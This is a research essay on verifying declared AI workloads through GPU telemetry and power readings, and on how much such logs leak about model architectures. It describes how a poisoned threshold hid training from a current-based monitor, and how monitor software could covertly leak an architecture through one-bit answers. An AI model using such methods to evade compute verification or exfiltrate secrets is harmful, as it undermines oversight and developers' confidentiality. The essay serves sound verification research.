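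The closest test of slow telemetry on transformers gives some grounds for concern. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, seven times per second. Both quantities are among Rahman and Tajdari's nine. Chaudhuri's team built nine transformers with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 attention heads, and made 100 two-minute recordings of each. A classifier trained on 80% of the recordings got the number of heads right in all the others. It then got the number of layers right for 96% of the recordings of models with 16 heads, and for all of those with 8 or 32.

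Every test recording came from a model the classifier had already seen, so this was closed-set identification. The classifier could have recognised each model by its overall power draw and heating, then reported that model's depth. A test on published models has the same weakness. The two from Meta had 12 and 24 layers, so perfect accuracy meant choosing correctly between two options. On a small laptop GPU, Chaudhuri and colleagues also saw power rise in steps, with more steps for deeper models. That looks more like a measurement of structure, but they attribute the steps themselves to the growing text and didn't test the pattern on models of unknown depth.

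When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak to Nvidia, the company replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing. It was also evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

It is fair to call one-second readings "privacy-preserving" for weights, since recovering even a few hundred weights took far more detailed measurements. The description is probably fair for the dimensions of individual layers too, though nobody has tested this. However, the readings may reveal the approximate size of a model, or which of several known models is running.

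### Who reads the log

An honest verifier may need to learn part of the architecture anyway, for example to check a limit on model size. The risk is that others learn it too, perhaps because an inspector later takes a job with a competitor. Deleting logs soon after each check would remove much of this risk.

A rival state acting as verifier would have reason to look for more than the agreement requires. It could buy the same accelerators, record the memory traffic of open models running on them, and use the recordings to learn how to read the logs. Its own AI developers could then recognise what was new in a design. An ordinary verifier might prepare in the same way for legitimate reasons, so the preparation alone wouldn't reveal the motive.

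Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. They say one main reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system is that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. They argue that the tradeoff may disappear if a check reveals only whether the inspected party is complying, or if the rival's own intelligence work would have uncovered anything else the check reveals. The second condition probably holds for a model's rough size but not for an unpublished kind of layer.

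Someone outside the agreement could steal stored logs. An archive may cover several developers over several years, whereas an attacker with an antenna captures only what runs while they are there. The thief could also keep the archive until better methods of analysis appear. To avoid creating a central archive, each developer could keep its own log and give the verifier only hashes, as in Cankaya and colleagues' scheme for network traffic.

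### Raw export or an answer computed on the chip

A verifier who only needs to know whether a GPU is doing the declared work could find out without receiving the log. Kimpson (2026) tested such a check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a sensor on the GPU's power supply instead of software on the chip. The verifier records the current while the GPU does the work the operator has declared, such as reading prompts and writing tokens, and the check raises an alarm when the current later looks different. It detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of recordings and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a single H200 and a small transformer with 168 million weights.

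An alarm reveals almost nothing about architecture, but the recordings it is based on might reveal a lot. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings per second, four times the rate Maia and colleagues needed to reconstruct image classifiers. The check uses only 25 numbers calculated from each five-second window, so the device could calculate them and then delete the roughly one million readings they came from.

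However, a verifier may want to keep the original recordings in case the operator has tampered with them. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of training, and declared work set off no alarms that would have revealed the problem.

Even a very small output can reveal an architecture, because an architecture can be described in a few bytes. Suppose a transformer can have up to 128 layers, a width of up to 16,384 and a feed-forward dimension of up to 65,536, both in steps of 128, and up to 128 query heads and 128 key-value heads. Any combination fits in 37 bits, or five bytes. If a monitor sent a one-bit yes-or-no answer every 30 seconds, malicious software could use those answers to transmit the whole architecture in under 20 minutes. The developer would therefore have to inspect the software before allowing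 it to run.

Software that works as intended can also leak information if the verifier is free to choose the questions. Suppose the verifier can ask whether a model has more than a certain number of weights, choosing a new number each time. Ten answers would be enough to find the size of any model with up to 1,024 billion weights to the nearest billion. Fixing the questions in advance would prevent this.

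On-chip answers also require trust in the hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines the protected areas that confidential computing uses, which can prove to an outsider what software they are running. This proof covers one virtual machine, but the operator could start a second on the same chip. By Gloria Z's estimate, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could do 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. Performance counters could help account for the whole chip, but attackers have used them to extract secrets from confidential computing. Gloria Z hopes that power and network measurements preserve privacy but is unsure how detailed they can be. The essay leaves open whether auditors could judge the software properly if the model's architecture stayed secret.

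A third option is to combine many users' data, as *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) does for chip makers. Each GPU measures a small sample of its kernels and encrypts the results. A server adds up the encrypted results from many users without being able to read them, and the chip maker decrypts only the totals. The average slowdown was 0.045%, so sampling kernels on a large scale looks practical. The system keeps the order of the kernels secret because that order can identify the application.

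This design wouldn't transfer easily to an agreement between rivals. It assumes that the server and the chip maker follow the rules and don't collude. It also protects users by combining their data into a total, but a secret model may have only one user, in which case the total would describe that model alone.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test most of these estimates without access to any secret model. They could split large open models, such as Kimi K3, across many current accelerators and run them while serving many users at once. They would log each run per kernel, per millisecond, per second and per job, then give the logs to a team that didn't know which models had produced them. The team's training data would have to exclude whole families of models, so that the team had to reconstruct those architectures rather than recognize them. The results should include the share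 of architectures recovered completely and a comparison with simple guesses, since guessing 32 layers would have beaten Ellis and colleagues' timing method.

No published study appears to have measured how much architecture a memory-traffic log would give away. Chaudhuri and colleagues used real telemetry, but only from models their classifier had been trained on. Xiao and colleagues recorded memory activity in 115,000 runs, but they used the recordings to prepare a radio attack, and each network ran on a single consumer GPU. The readings in Wave are detailed enough, but its solver only checks a size limit and doesn't identify the exact architecture.

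Gargiulo and Kulp's public recordings could be used to start testing whether taking fewer readings per second hides a model's number of layers before it hides training. The researchers measured the current drawn by one H200 while it ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times for each kind of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen, but they didn't report testing whether the recordings reveal a model's depth. In most of the inference recordings, the GPU processed 4,096 tokens at once, so a layer of an 8-billion-weight model should last roughly 2 milliseconds, long enough to show up at 10 million readings per second. Reducing the rate to 38,000 readings per second lowered the classifier's accuracy only to about 95%. The recordings contain no memory traffic and no model generating text one token at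 a time, so they couldn't settle the question for traffic logs.
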